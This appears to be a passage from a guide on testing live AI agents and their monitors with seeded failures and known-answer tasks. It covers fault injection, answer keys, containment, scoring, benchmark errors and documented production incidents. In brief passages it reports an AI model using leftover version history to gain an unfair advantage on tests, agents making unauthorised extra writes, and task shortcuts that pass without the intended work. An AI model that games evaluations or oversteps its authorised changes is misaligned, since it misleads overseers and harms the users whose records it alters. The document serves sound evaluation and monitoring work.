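The machine takes its weapon images from a library. Officers who have seen the same pistol several times may recognise the picture, so a high score on the library does not guarantee that they would spot a new design of weapon. An image that blends badly with the bag may also stand out in a way that a real weapon would not. For an agent's monitor, the equivalent of this library is a set of seeded failures that somebody built once and never renewed, particularly if the developers have also used the set to tune the monitor.

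Threat image projection tests only part of the security check. The weapon exists only on the screen, so the exercise can't show whether a colleague would have found it when searching the bag by hand. To test that, an airport has to send someone through with a real object. Similarly, a deployer has to send a seeded task through the live agent to test the agent and its monitor together. Seeded failures skip the agent, so they show how well the monitor would catch a certain mistake but not whether the agent ever makes it.

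### Faults injected into an agent's tools

Researchers also plant faults in the tools that an agent uses. They might make the order database time out or return a wrong delivery date, and then watch what the agent does. This tests the agent, not its monitor. The tester knows what went wrong in the tool but not how the run will end, because the agent may notice the fault and work around it. An injected tool fault alone therefore does not make a run a seeded failure.

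Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. Most trials included a single fault at a chosen point. Some faults produced an error message because the tool timed out, vanished or rejected the agent's request after the name of an input had changed. In other cases, the tool returned a plausible result with something wrong in it, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

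The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message and in 58.8% of those with a silent wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without any injected fault, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, about half the effect of an error message. Some of the reports in fault-free trials were justified, since the simulated settings produce errors of their own, such as failed logins. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply. The agents' weakness at catching silent wrong values should still worry a deployer, because these values leave no error in the logs either.

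A one-sentence instruction to check each result made no difference to detection. Kraishan cites earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did help models notice a faulty calculator. Those models were asked to accept or reject a tool's output, whereas Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer job.

Kraishan also shows why such a test needs fault-free runs for comparison. He counted an agent as recovered if the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so a tester without this baseline would have blamed the injected faults for many differences that arise anyway. Compared with this baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Some faults never took effect because the agent didn't call the affected tool. The missing-tool fault occurred in only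 71% of the trials meant to have it, and Kraishan excluded the rest. Including them would have credited agents with recovering from a fault they never encountered.

It is also hard to decide what an agent's failure to notice a fault proves. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. In one type of fault, the agent asks the booking system to change a flight, and the system reports success but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent then wrongly tells the customer that the flight has been changed. If the agent had opened the reservation after requesting the change and seen the old flight before telling the customer, it ignored evidence it already had. If it opened the reservation only after telling the customer, or not at all, it relied on the tool's report.

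A simple count of agents that passed on the false information would treat these runs alike. He and colleagues argue that a test is evidence that an agent ignored the facts only if the contradicting information reached the agent before it first used the false information, and was enough to expose the fault. For example, a list of the colours a shirt is sold in does not show that an order lists the wrong colour unless the agent knows which shirt the customer bought. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the injected fault and the contradicting information appeared at some point, but it appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of them. Counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would give more than twice as many as the records support.

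An agent that believes a tool without checking may be at fault. The test by He and colleagues includes a fault only if the agent could have discovered it in time with its ordinary tools. Whether the agent should have checked depends on the deployer's rules. If a shop requires the agent to reopen an order after every change, an agent that skips this step has failed, and the tester can record that in the answer key. Without such a rule, the test mainly shows that the agent trusts its tools, as most shop assistants do.

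Tool faults can also produce failures for testing the monitor. When an injected fault leads an agent to a wrong outcome in a test environment, and the database confirms it, the record of that run can go into the monitor's queue as a seeded failure. The agent made the mistake and wrote the messages around it, so the record has none of the contradictions that an edited one may contain. But these failures all begin with a broken tool, so the monitor's recall on them is a poor guide to how often it would catch an agent that had misread the returns policy.

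## How is a seeded task built, placed and scored in a live agent?

A seeded task has to run through the live agent, whereas a seeded failure only needs a convincing record. Because the agent may move real money or write to real people, the tester plans the whole run, including the cleanup, before sending anything.

### Choosing and writing the task

Testers can take tasks from past failures or from a list of what users ask for and how often. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which they can find in the bug tracker and the support queue. These tasks show whether a fix still works, but they are harder for the agent than the average request, so testers can't use them to estimate its overall failure rate. For that, they need tasks drawn from the list of user requests. Testers have to leave out requests if no rule determines the right answer. For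 example, a shop can seed "can I still return this coat?" but not "which of these coats suits me?"

The next step is to write the task so that only one outcome is correct. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The agent must also be able to work out everything it will be scored on. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the scoring program checked only one location.

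A person should then complete the task by hand with the agent's own tools. This proves that the task can be done, and the resulting changes in the shop's systems provide a first draft of the answer key. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated service tasks, a person attempted selected tasks that every model had failed and completed them. In Anthropic's experience, when an agent fails a task on every attempt, the cause is usually a flaw in the task.

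*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic check that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. The second requirement matters for the late refund request, where the correct outcome is that no money leaves the shop. An agent that never replied would pass a check of the payment ledger, so the answer key must also require an action, such as a reply explaining that the return period has ended.

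This check is far from enough on its own. Over 1,451 rounds of automated task-building, Huang and colleagues' system rejected 349 candidates for failing it, and a reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had passed. The problem the reviewing model found most often was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work.

Testers can find some of these faults by giving the scoring program results they know to be wrong. Xiao and Cai did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), using an office task in which an agent must tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Replies that gave the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget received full marks.

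### Preparing the account

The refund request needs an account, an order and a plausible history. Dates should be set relative to the day the request is sent, since an order that arrived 20 days ago will be past a 30-day deadline in less than two weeks. Each task should also have its own account, or the agent may find earlier test requests and its own answers in the customer's history. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

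The hardest decision is how far to separate the test account from real customers, because more separation makes the test safer but leaves more of the live system untested.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, first ran its software tests in a separate copy of its systems. According to *Moving e2e testing into production with multi-tenancy for increased speed and reliability* (Banda, 2022), teams neglected the copy or installed unstable software on it, and it became less like the live system. DoorDash then moved the tests into the live system but kept them strictly separate from real users. Test customers, unlike real ones, don't need a phone number. They have their own database and can't order from real stores, and test couriers receive only test orders. This separation protects real stores, couriers and customers, but the tests would miss a fault in the live customer database or in a real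 store's connection to DoorDash.

Uber (2024) separates its test users less strictly. Most requests concern a single account, so using a test account already limits the damage a test can do. For the few operations that involve several accounts, such as matching riders with drivers, Uber either sends test data to a separate store or labels it and keeps it in the live database. Labeling suits seeding better because the agent then searches the same database it uses for customers. However, any query that doesn't filter by the label will mix test orders with real ones.

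Facebook's engineers faced a similar choice when they built simulated users that ran on the company's real infrastructure. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, distinguish "platform realism", the extent to which a test uses the real platform, from "end user realism", how faithfully the simulated users behave like real ones. A seeded task needs both, and walling off the account mainly reduces platform realism. Ahlgren and colleagues also point out that a read-only simulated user can work on real platform data without affecting anyone. A seeded question about opening hours therefore needs hardly any barriers, and the tester can reserve them for actions that reach beyond the test account.

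| Side effect | Containment | What the test no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Refund goes to a card that the shop owns | Problems with other banks and types of card |
| Payment | Payment provider's test mode | Whether the live payment connection works |
| Shipment | Warehouse holds parcels for test addresses before packing | Whether the right goods are packed and arrive |
| Message to an outsider | Tester's mailbox replaces the outsider's address, and a filter stops mail to any other address | Whether the outsider receives the message and can act on it |
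| Escalation to staff | Case goes to a colleague who knows about the test | How quickly and how well ordinary staff handle it |

For refunds, a card the shop owns is usually the better choice, because the money goes from the shop to itself, less any fees, and the ledger records a real payment. Shipments and messages are harder to reverse, so they justify stronger barriers. Letting an escalation reach ordinary staff would test the whole service, but would take up the time of people who may not have agreed to the test.

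Containment can also change what the agent does. If a filter blocks a message and returns an error, the agent may apologise, try another route or escalate the case. The filter should therefore sit behind the agent's tool and return the usual confirmation, while a log records the message and the intended address. An attempt to send an invoice to the wrong person then counts as a failure, even though nobody receives it.

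### Sending the task

The seeded request should enter through a version of the app or website that customers use. Facebook's simulated users skipped the interface and called the company's internal software directly, which was sensible for studying how users interact. In a test of a shop's agent, the same shortcut would miss a login page that loses the customer's order number, or a routing rule that sends Spanish speakers to an older model. The test account should also have the same permissions as a customer's, because an account with staff rights might let the agent approve a refund that it couldn't approve for a customer.

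The tester needs a label on each test request to find it later. In Uber's *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE*, a label travels with every test request, and the logging, messaging and alerting systems recognise it while the services treat the request like any other. With an agent, the label must stay out of everything the model reads, including the customer's name and the notes on the order. The tester can check this by reading the complete input to the model for a few runs. The agent may still notice the test by other means.

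When there are hundreds of tasks, another language model usually plays the customer. It needs a sheet of facts and an instruction not to invent others. If it invents a fact that changes the correct outcome, the run is invalid.

Tasks should arrive at random times. Paxson, in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, a 1998 guide to measuring internet traffic, gives two objections to a fixed schedule. It can coincide with a regular pattern in the system, and anyone who knows the schedule can prepare for it. A tester who sends everything at 3 a.m. would never see what happens when the order system is busy. Paxson prefers random waits that make the next measurement impossible to predict:

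wait before the next task = −ln(U) / λ

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is the average number of tasks per hour. For 20 tasks a day, λ is 20/24 and the average wait is 72 minutes.

This spreads the tasks evenly over the day, but customers may send most of their requests in the evening. To estimate the failure rate across all requests, it is better to let each organic request trigger a seeded one with a fixed probability. With 10,000 requests a day and a probability of 1 in 500, the tester still sends about 20 tasks a day, but most arrive when the shop is busy. This rule is just as unpredictable, and Paxson describes using it to choose which passing data to record.

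### Scoring the final state

To score a run, the tester compares the shop's records from before and after it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) scores 507 simulated business cases mainly this way. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, whatever steps the agent took. It also looks for extra effects, such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated ones.

An agent that refunds the right order but also deletes the customer's address will pass if the answer key covers only the requested change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls writes that go beyond what the user authorised "collateral damage". Detecting it requires a key that specifies which records and fields may change, whether the agent may notify anyone, and whether related records in other tools are part of the request.

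In one test from *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 runs. In 18, the agent left the status field alone but altered other text, such as a description or a work note. The test's built-in scoring program checked the status and passed all 18. It is less clear how often this matters in ordinary work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also used scoring programs that checked only for the requested result, but an audit of the agents' requests found that duplicates and unrequested writes were rare. Still, if an agent seldom fails at the main task, even rare damage can be a large share of its failures.

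Under the strictest rule, a run fails if the agent makes any change that the task did not call for. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies this rule by comparing all the records in a sealed test environment before and after each run. In a live shop, thousands of other customers change the database during the run, so a full comparison would count their orders as the agent's changes. The tester can instead compare everything attached to the test account, then check the log of every write the agent made during the run to see whether it changed another customer's record.

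An action can trigger other changes automatically, as when a refund cancels loyalty points, alters the stock count and sends a receipt. If the answer key doesn't allow for these changes, every correct run will be scored as a failure. The tester can find most of them in the changes recorded when a person completed the task by hand. The tester also has to wait before taking the final reading, since a refund may reach the ledger only overnight.

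Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, describes all-or-nothing scoring for Salesforce's tests, where a task succeeds only if the agent makes every required change and no forbidden one. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but doesn't issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Calculating a failure rate requires a pass or fail for each run, but the tester can keep the information partial credit would give by also recording which checks failed.

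Repeating a failed run until it passes would make the estimated failure rate too low. Uber's software tests pass at least 90% of the time on each attempt, and repeating the failures raises that to 99.9%. This makes sense when random failures are a nuisance, but someone testing an agent wants to count them. If an agent fails one request in ten at random and the tester accepts any success in three attempts, the agent will appear to fail one in a thousand.

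Another Uber practice carries over better. Uber runs each test of new code on the current version too. If both fail, the test or the live system is broken, and if only the new code fails, the change probably caused the fault. An agent's tester could run a short fixed program through the same order and payment systems alongside each seeded task. If both the agent and the program fail, the order system was probably down, and the tester can apply the rule set beforehand for such runs.

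### Cleaning up

The tester saves the final records before undoing anything, because the clean-up destroys the evidence. Then the shop cancels any new order, returns the goods to stock and reverses the loyalty points. If the agent changed something outside the test account, the shop repairs that first.

Seeded runs also have to stay out of sales figures, refund rates and satisfaction scores. Ahlgren and colleagues note that this is possible only if the platform can tell simulated users from real ones. The label on each request lets the platform do this, but the people or software monitoring the agent must not see it. A monitor that sees the label can check test runs more closely, and its recall on seeded tasks would then be a poor estimate of its recall on real ones.

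Testers can more easily overlook the effects of seeded tasks on training data and memory. If a model later learns from the shop's conversations, it may learn the answers to the seeded tasks. A deployer that rents its model has to arrange with the provider how to prevent this. Some agents also keep notes between conversations. A note such as "customers often accept store credit after the deadline" could come from a simulated customer and then influence replies to real ones, so the tester should delete such notes after each run. Turning the memory off during the test would be safer, but the test would then miss any mistakes that the memory causes.

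### When the answer key is wrong

The "known" correct outcome of a seeded task is the one somebody wrote down, and it may be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had previously recommended. The benchmark's tasks come from the history of real software projects, and an agent passes if its code passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. In a parallel review with five software engineers per flagged task, the count was 249. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so more of them may be broken.

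Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Such errors don't always lower the score. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

A deployer's own seeded tasks should be more reliable than those in SWE-bench Pro, because a tester can write a refund request around one clear rule. OpenAI explains that the text and tests in SWE-bench Pro were written for people who could discuss them at length. But tasks written for testing also need repairs. Human reviewers found that 101 of the 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* needed correction. In a benchmark of tax calculations, Xiao and Cai found that 27 of 300 answers were wrong because the program that produced the key allowed a negative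 amount on a line where the tax form requires zero.

Wrong answer keys distort the measured failure rate most when the agent is good. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks and 5% of the keys reject the correct outcome. The measured failure rate will be about 7%, and roughly seven in ten of the recorded failures will come from the tester's wrong keys.

The scoring program can be wrong even when the key is right. In another tax benchmark, Xiao and Cai found a program that deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an error in the key for a travel task. The agent left the database in the correct state and told the customer that her remaining flights cost $708, but the key gave $1,628 because it included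 the flights she had asked to cancel.

A task can have more than one defensible outcome when the policy the agent must follow is ambiguous. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids changing a flight on a basic economy ticket but lets any passenger pay for a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Offering this and refusing it are both defensible, but the answer key accepts only one.

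Cao found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks had gaps of this kind. Three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on these tasks and 51% on the others. The difference was 32 points for GPT-5 and about 5 for each of the other two, so the unclear policy also distorted the comparison between models. Seven tasks are too few to put much weight on the exact figures. The benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven but left the policy unchanged, and settled the upgrade question in opposite ways in two tasks.

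A deployer can do better because it owns the policy. Cao suggests looking for gaps in the policy before writing any answer keys, by asking whether each rule covers the case at hand, what happens at its limits, whether it combines clearly with other rules, and what assumptions it depends on. The shop can then clarify the rule, which also helps its customers. If it prefers to leave a choice open, the key should accept every defensible outcome.

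**Policies that change.** A key can also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas, the request about a 45-day-old order should end in a refund, but the old key will fail an agent that follows the new rule. Each key therefore needs a record of the rule it depends on and the date somebody last checked it. A program could read the current return period from the shop's policy page and update the keys automatically. But if that page is out of date and the agent reads it too, the agent's wrong answer will match the key and pass.

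Because failures are few, a person can usually audit all of them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives useful questions for this: does the answer key contradict the written policy, does it contradict what the agent's tools returned, or does the request allow more than one reading? The reviewer should also check a random sample of passes. Otherwise every correction will favour the agent, and keys that accept wrong outcomes will stay in use.

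After fixing a key or a scoring program, the tester can rescore all the saved runs of that task, including those that passed. Xiao and Cai point out that if the fix changes what the agent reads, the old runs don't answer the new question, so the tester has to run the task again.

### Generating variants

A live agent shouldn't receive the same seeded text twice, because repetition makes a test easier to recognise and a fraud filter may block identical refund requests.

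Huang and colleagues generate "sibling tasks", which keep the condition they think caused a failure and change other details, such as the subject, data, names or output format. For the late refund, the fixed condition is an order past its deadline with no exception that applies. A program can randomly choose the goods, price, days since delivery and customer's earlier purchases, and calculate the correct outcome from these values. A language model then writes each request in a different voice, from one curt line to three rambling paragraphs.

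The rewriting is the risky part because it can change the facts. A model asked to make a customer sound more natural may add that the zip "never really closed properly", which turns an unwanted coat into a faulty one. A person or a second model should check that each version contains the facts on the sheet and adds nothing that could affect the outcome. Another program can compare each new version with all earlier ones and discard it if it is too similar.

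Variants also show how far a failure extends. Huang and colleagues tested 94 suspected causes of failure on at least three sibling tasks each. In 48 cases, the agent didn't repeat the error on any sibling, which suggests that something particular to the original task caused it. A tester who kept sending the same refund request might mistake the agent's trouble with one odd sentence for a problem with refunds.

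Variants of a template share its mistakes. If the tester has misread the returns policy, all 300 variants will have wrong keys, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. The person who checks the template should therefore work out the correct outcome from the policy before seeing the key.

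## What have known-answer checks on live AI systems found?

Anthropic twice discovered that its Claude models or its coding agent had been working badly for weeks. These are the best-documented faults in live AI systems, and both times users noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it. Outsiders have also found errors by asking live systems known-answer questions, but they couldn't make anyone correct them.

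### Three server faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic writes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that these complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August the company began an investigation that found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

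From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for extremely long inputs and gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

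Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put a very unlikely character or word into a reply. It could insert Thai into an answer to an English prompt, or an obvious syntax error into code. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a notice from Anthropic that Opus 4.1 had been giving worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. The dates match this fault. A daily test would have had two or three chances to catch it on that model.

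The remaining fault was harder to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, mostly from the likely candidates. On one type of chip, the software found those candidates with a shortcut that sometimes gave completely wrong results. From December 2024, a workaround for a related problem hid this fault, until engineers removed the workaround in late August. The fault then appeared only with certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). It also changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and found user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

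Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and had released them to a small group first. It says this wasn't enough mainly because its evaluations were too noisy and because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that writes a faulty line of code, notices the error and repairs it will pass any test that scores only the final state. Counting this as a pass is correct when measuring a failure rate, because the user got working code, but it hides an early sign of trouble. Recording how many steps and corrections each task took would preserve that sign.

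A test can also miss a fault because of where it enters the system. A request sent straight to a correctly configured server can't be misrouted, and a test on a quiet server may never produce the batch size that triggers a fault. Even a test that took the same route as customers' requests would have had difficulty detecting the misrouting in early August, because the failure rate could have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request had failed.

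Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported. Seeded tasks avoid this obstacle because testers can read all of their own conversations.

After the investigation, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors such as the misrouting. Running evaluations this way amounts to seeding if the tasks have answer keys. The company also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It still asked users to keep reporting problems, because evaluations and monitoring had not been enough.

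### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

About six months later, users again noticed a problem before tests detected it. By early March 2026, Anthropic was investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The service that gives other companies direct access to Claude was unaffected, so a tester who sent tasks straight to the model would have found nothing wrong.

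On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering. At the higher setting, Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks at the lower setting, and Anthropic decided to accept the loss in quality. Users disagreed with that decision, and the company reversed it on 7 April. Known-answer tasks can show that a faster agent makes a few more mistakes, but they don't measure whether users would prefer to wait longer for better answers.

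The change of 26 March was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the agent can see why it made each edit. It also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, which makes the next message cheaper. This copy expires after an hour without activity, making the next message expensive. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) would use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

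To reduce this cost, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, a bug made Claude Code keep removing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but increasingly lacked the reasoning behind its actions. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code in their work. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

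A seeded task could have caught this bug only if the tester had started a job, left it idle for over an hour, and then asked for more work that depended on the earlier reasoning. Real users take breaks that long in normal use. A test program can easily do the same, but only if somebody thinks to include the wait. The bug also made each later message more expensive, and Anthropic believes this is why users complained that their allowances were running out too fast. A tester whose task included the wait might have seen the cost per task rise even if the finished code still passed.

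Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty code changes. With access to all the relevant code, a reviewer based on Opus 4.7 found the bug, but one based on Opus 4.6 didn't. This was a known-answer test of a monitor, with a real past mistake as the planted fault. One fault is too few for a useful estimate of recall, but the result led Anthropic to give its reviewer access to more code.

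On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. To investigate the complaints, engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time, testing each change with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation had. When a team runs many evaluations, one score may drop by chance, although the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

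According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had earlier pointed out that it listed changes in its public changelog, and it acknowledged the three engineering missteps only on 23 April. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting examples that engineers could reproduce.

Complaints prompted the investigation in both years. The table shows what a seeded task would have needed for a chance of detecting each problem.

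| Problem | When it affected users | What a seeded task would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, with fixes in September | The same route as customers' requests, and a very large number of runs |
| Stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A check of the text as well as the final state |
| Errors in choosing the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Repeated runs on busy live servers |
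| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Default settings and fairly hard tasks |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A pause of over an hour, then more work on the same job |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A wide range of tasks, run on the same model before and after |

A tester would have had to guess these requirements before the faults appeared, though they are easy to list in hindsight. Millions of users, however, together try nearly everything.

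However, users also raise many false alarms. In a January 2026 discussion from the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, the developer of another AI product said his heaviest users always say the model is getting worse, even when every statistic he has shows otherwise. More than once, he announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users thanked him for restoring the quality they had missed. This is one developer's anecdote, but it helps explain why Anthropic took weeks to separate real faults from ordinary grumbling.

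Users are also poor at finding causes. In an April 2026 discussion, some suggested that Anthropic was running a compressed version of the model to save computing power, or that too many people were using Claude over Easter, but Anthropic gave a quite different explanation. Its tests became useful after users complained, because engineers then knew something was wrong and could change one line at a time and measure the effect.

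Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. In its account of the 2026 problems, Anthropic doesn't mention the continuous evaluations on live systems it announced in 2025, so it is unclear whether these were running and missed the faults or only covered other parts of the system.

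### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the big model developers, set up a public tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 faults. The forum user qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, quotes its aim of detecting statistically significant drops in Claude Code's performance. Every day, MarginLab runs the latest public release of Claude Code, with the best Claude model available at the time, on SWE-bench Pro tasks chosen to reduce the risk that the model saw them in training.

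*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that MarginLab runs a daily sample of 50 tasks in the ordinary command-line program, with no software of its own in between. The requests therefore reach Anthropic the same way a customer's do. Besides the pass rate, the tracker shows token count, cost, running time and the number of tool calls.

This is close to seeding by an outsider, because the tasks have answer keys and run through the live product alongside paying customers' tasks. OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but they matter less here than they would for estimating a failure rate, because a fixed set of tasks with the same faulty keys can still show a change in performance.

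The main difficulty is the small sample size. With one day's 50 tasks, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points before the tracker treats the change as statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points with four weeks' 1,400. The tracker can therefore detect a sudden large drop within a day, but it needs about a month to detect a loss of three points.

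In the January discussion that frontpage reproduces, qwesr123 reported that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month. A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a bug in the program on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The bug probably can't explain the whole drop. To lower a monthly average by four points in two or three days, the pass rate would have had to fall by 40 to 60 points on those days, and users would surely have noticed.

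Another commenter in the discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-bench Pro builds, thought that much of the movement in the score could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many runs. A different commenter suggested that Anthropic might have tuned Claude Code's instructions too closely to benchmarks and was now adjusting them to real use. In that case, the score would fall while the product improved. The tracker can't rule this out, because it runs the same kind of coding task every day and has no data on what other customers ask for.

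There is little evidence on whether the tracker registered the problems of spring 2026. On 6 April, when the reduced reasoning and the bug that erased earlier reasoning were both still in place, StanAngeloff wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker was "reporting Nominal". This is only one user's remark about one day, but there are good reasons to expect the tracker to miss both problems. A benchmark task normally runs without an hour's break, so it would never have triggered the bug. The reduced reasoning should have affected the tracker if MarginLab left the setting at its default, but Anthropic's tests had found only a slight loss, which may have been below even the monthly threshold.

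The limit on reply length would have been even harder to detect from outside. Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Opus 4.7, and MarginLab always switches to the best model, so the new model's improvement would have hidden any loss from the limit. To separate the two effects, a tester would have had to keep running Opus 4.6, on which Anthropic found the same 3% drop.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, which also measures the daily pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, gives an idea of how large the improvement was. It puts Claude Code's normal level at about 54% with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7. A rise of 11 points would hide a drop of 3%. The normal level for each model is also the median of its first 14 days, which for Opus 4.7 include the days with the faulty instruction.

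Brown later saw the pass rate fall to about 52% and concluded that Claude Code really had become worse. With MarginLab's 50 daily tasks, a one-day fall of 13 points would be just short of statistically significant, though a whole week at that level would be clear evidence. Brown found no such change in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose pass rate stayed between 54% and 58% across three versions. He sells access to many competing models through one service, so he has a commercial interest in showing that any one of them can decline.

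Several people in both discussions pointed out that the provider may easily recognise a daily test from the same account. MarginLab's makers say they use an ordinary subscription, which means they get the same service as other subscribers unless Anthropic singles them out.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

Journalists can run known-answer checks on a chatbot without access to the system behind it if the correct answers are public. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. It only answered questions, so a tester had no database to inspect, and the law served as the answer key.

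The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the bot said employers could take their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income. Both are illegal in the city. According to TechRadar, the bot also said that businesses could refuse cash, and it gave wrong information about the minimum wage.

Such examples prove that the bot could be badly wrong about rules anyone can look up. They don't provide a failure rate, because reporters looking for mistakes will ask about rules a chatbot might get wrong, while a shopkeeper may mostly want to know which form to fill in. But a public service that tells employers they may keep their workers' tips needs fixing whether it does so in 2% or 20% of conversations.

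The city chose to leave the bot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He argued that it needed real-world experience to improve, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported, and the site warned visitors not to treat its answers as legal advice. That argument is weak for questions of this kind, because the city knew its own laws and could have put the same questions to the bot before any business owner relied on it.

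The bot ran for almost two more years. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced that he would end it to help close a budget gap (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). It was costing the city around half a million dollars. Vice reports that he then discontinued it. The journalists' test gave him a good argument for ending the bot, but the decision also took a change of mayor and a shortage of money.

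### Mystery shoppers in Taiwan

Mystery shopping has also begun to cover AI customer service. In November 2026, a Taiwanese association of service auditors published its fifth assessment of customer service centres. *AI客服鬼打牆惹民怨 神秘客實測146家企業揭服務痛點* (許, 2026) reports that 25 certified mystery shoppers tested 146 companies in nine industries, including through AI channels. Nine companies, about 6%, won a gold award.

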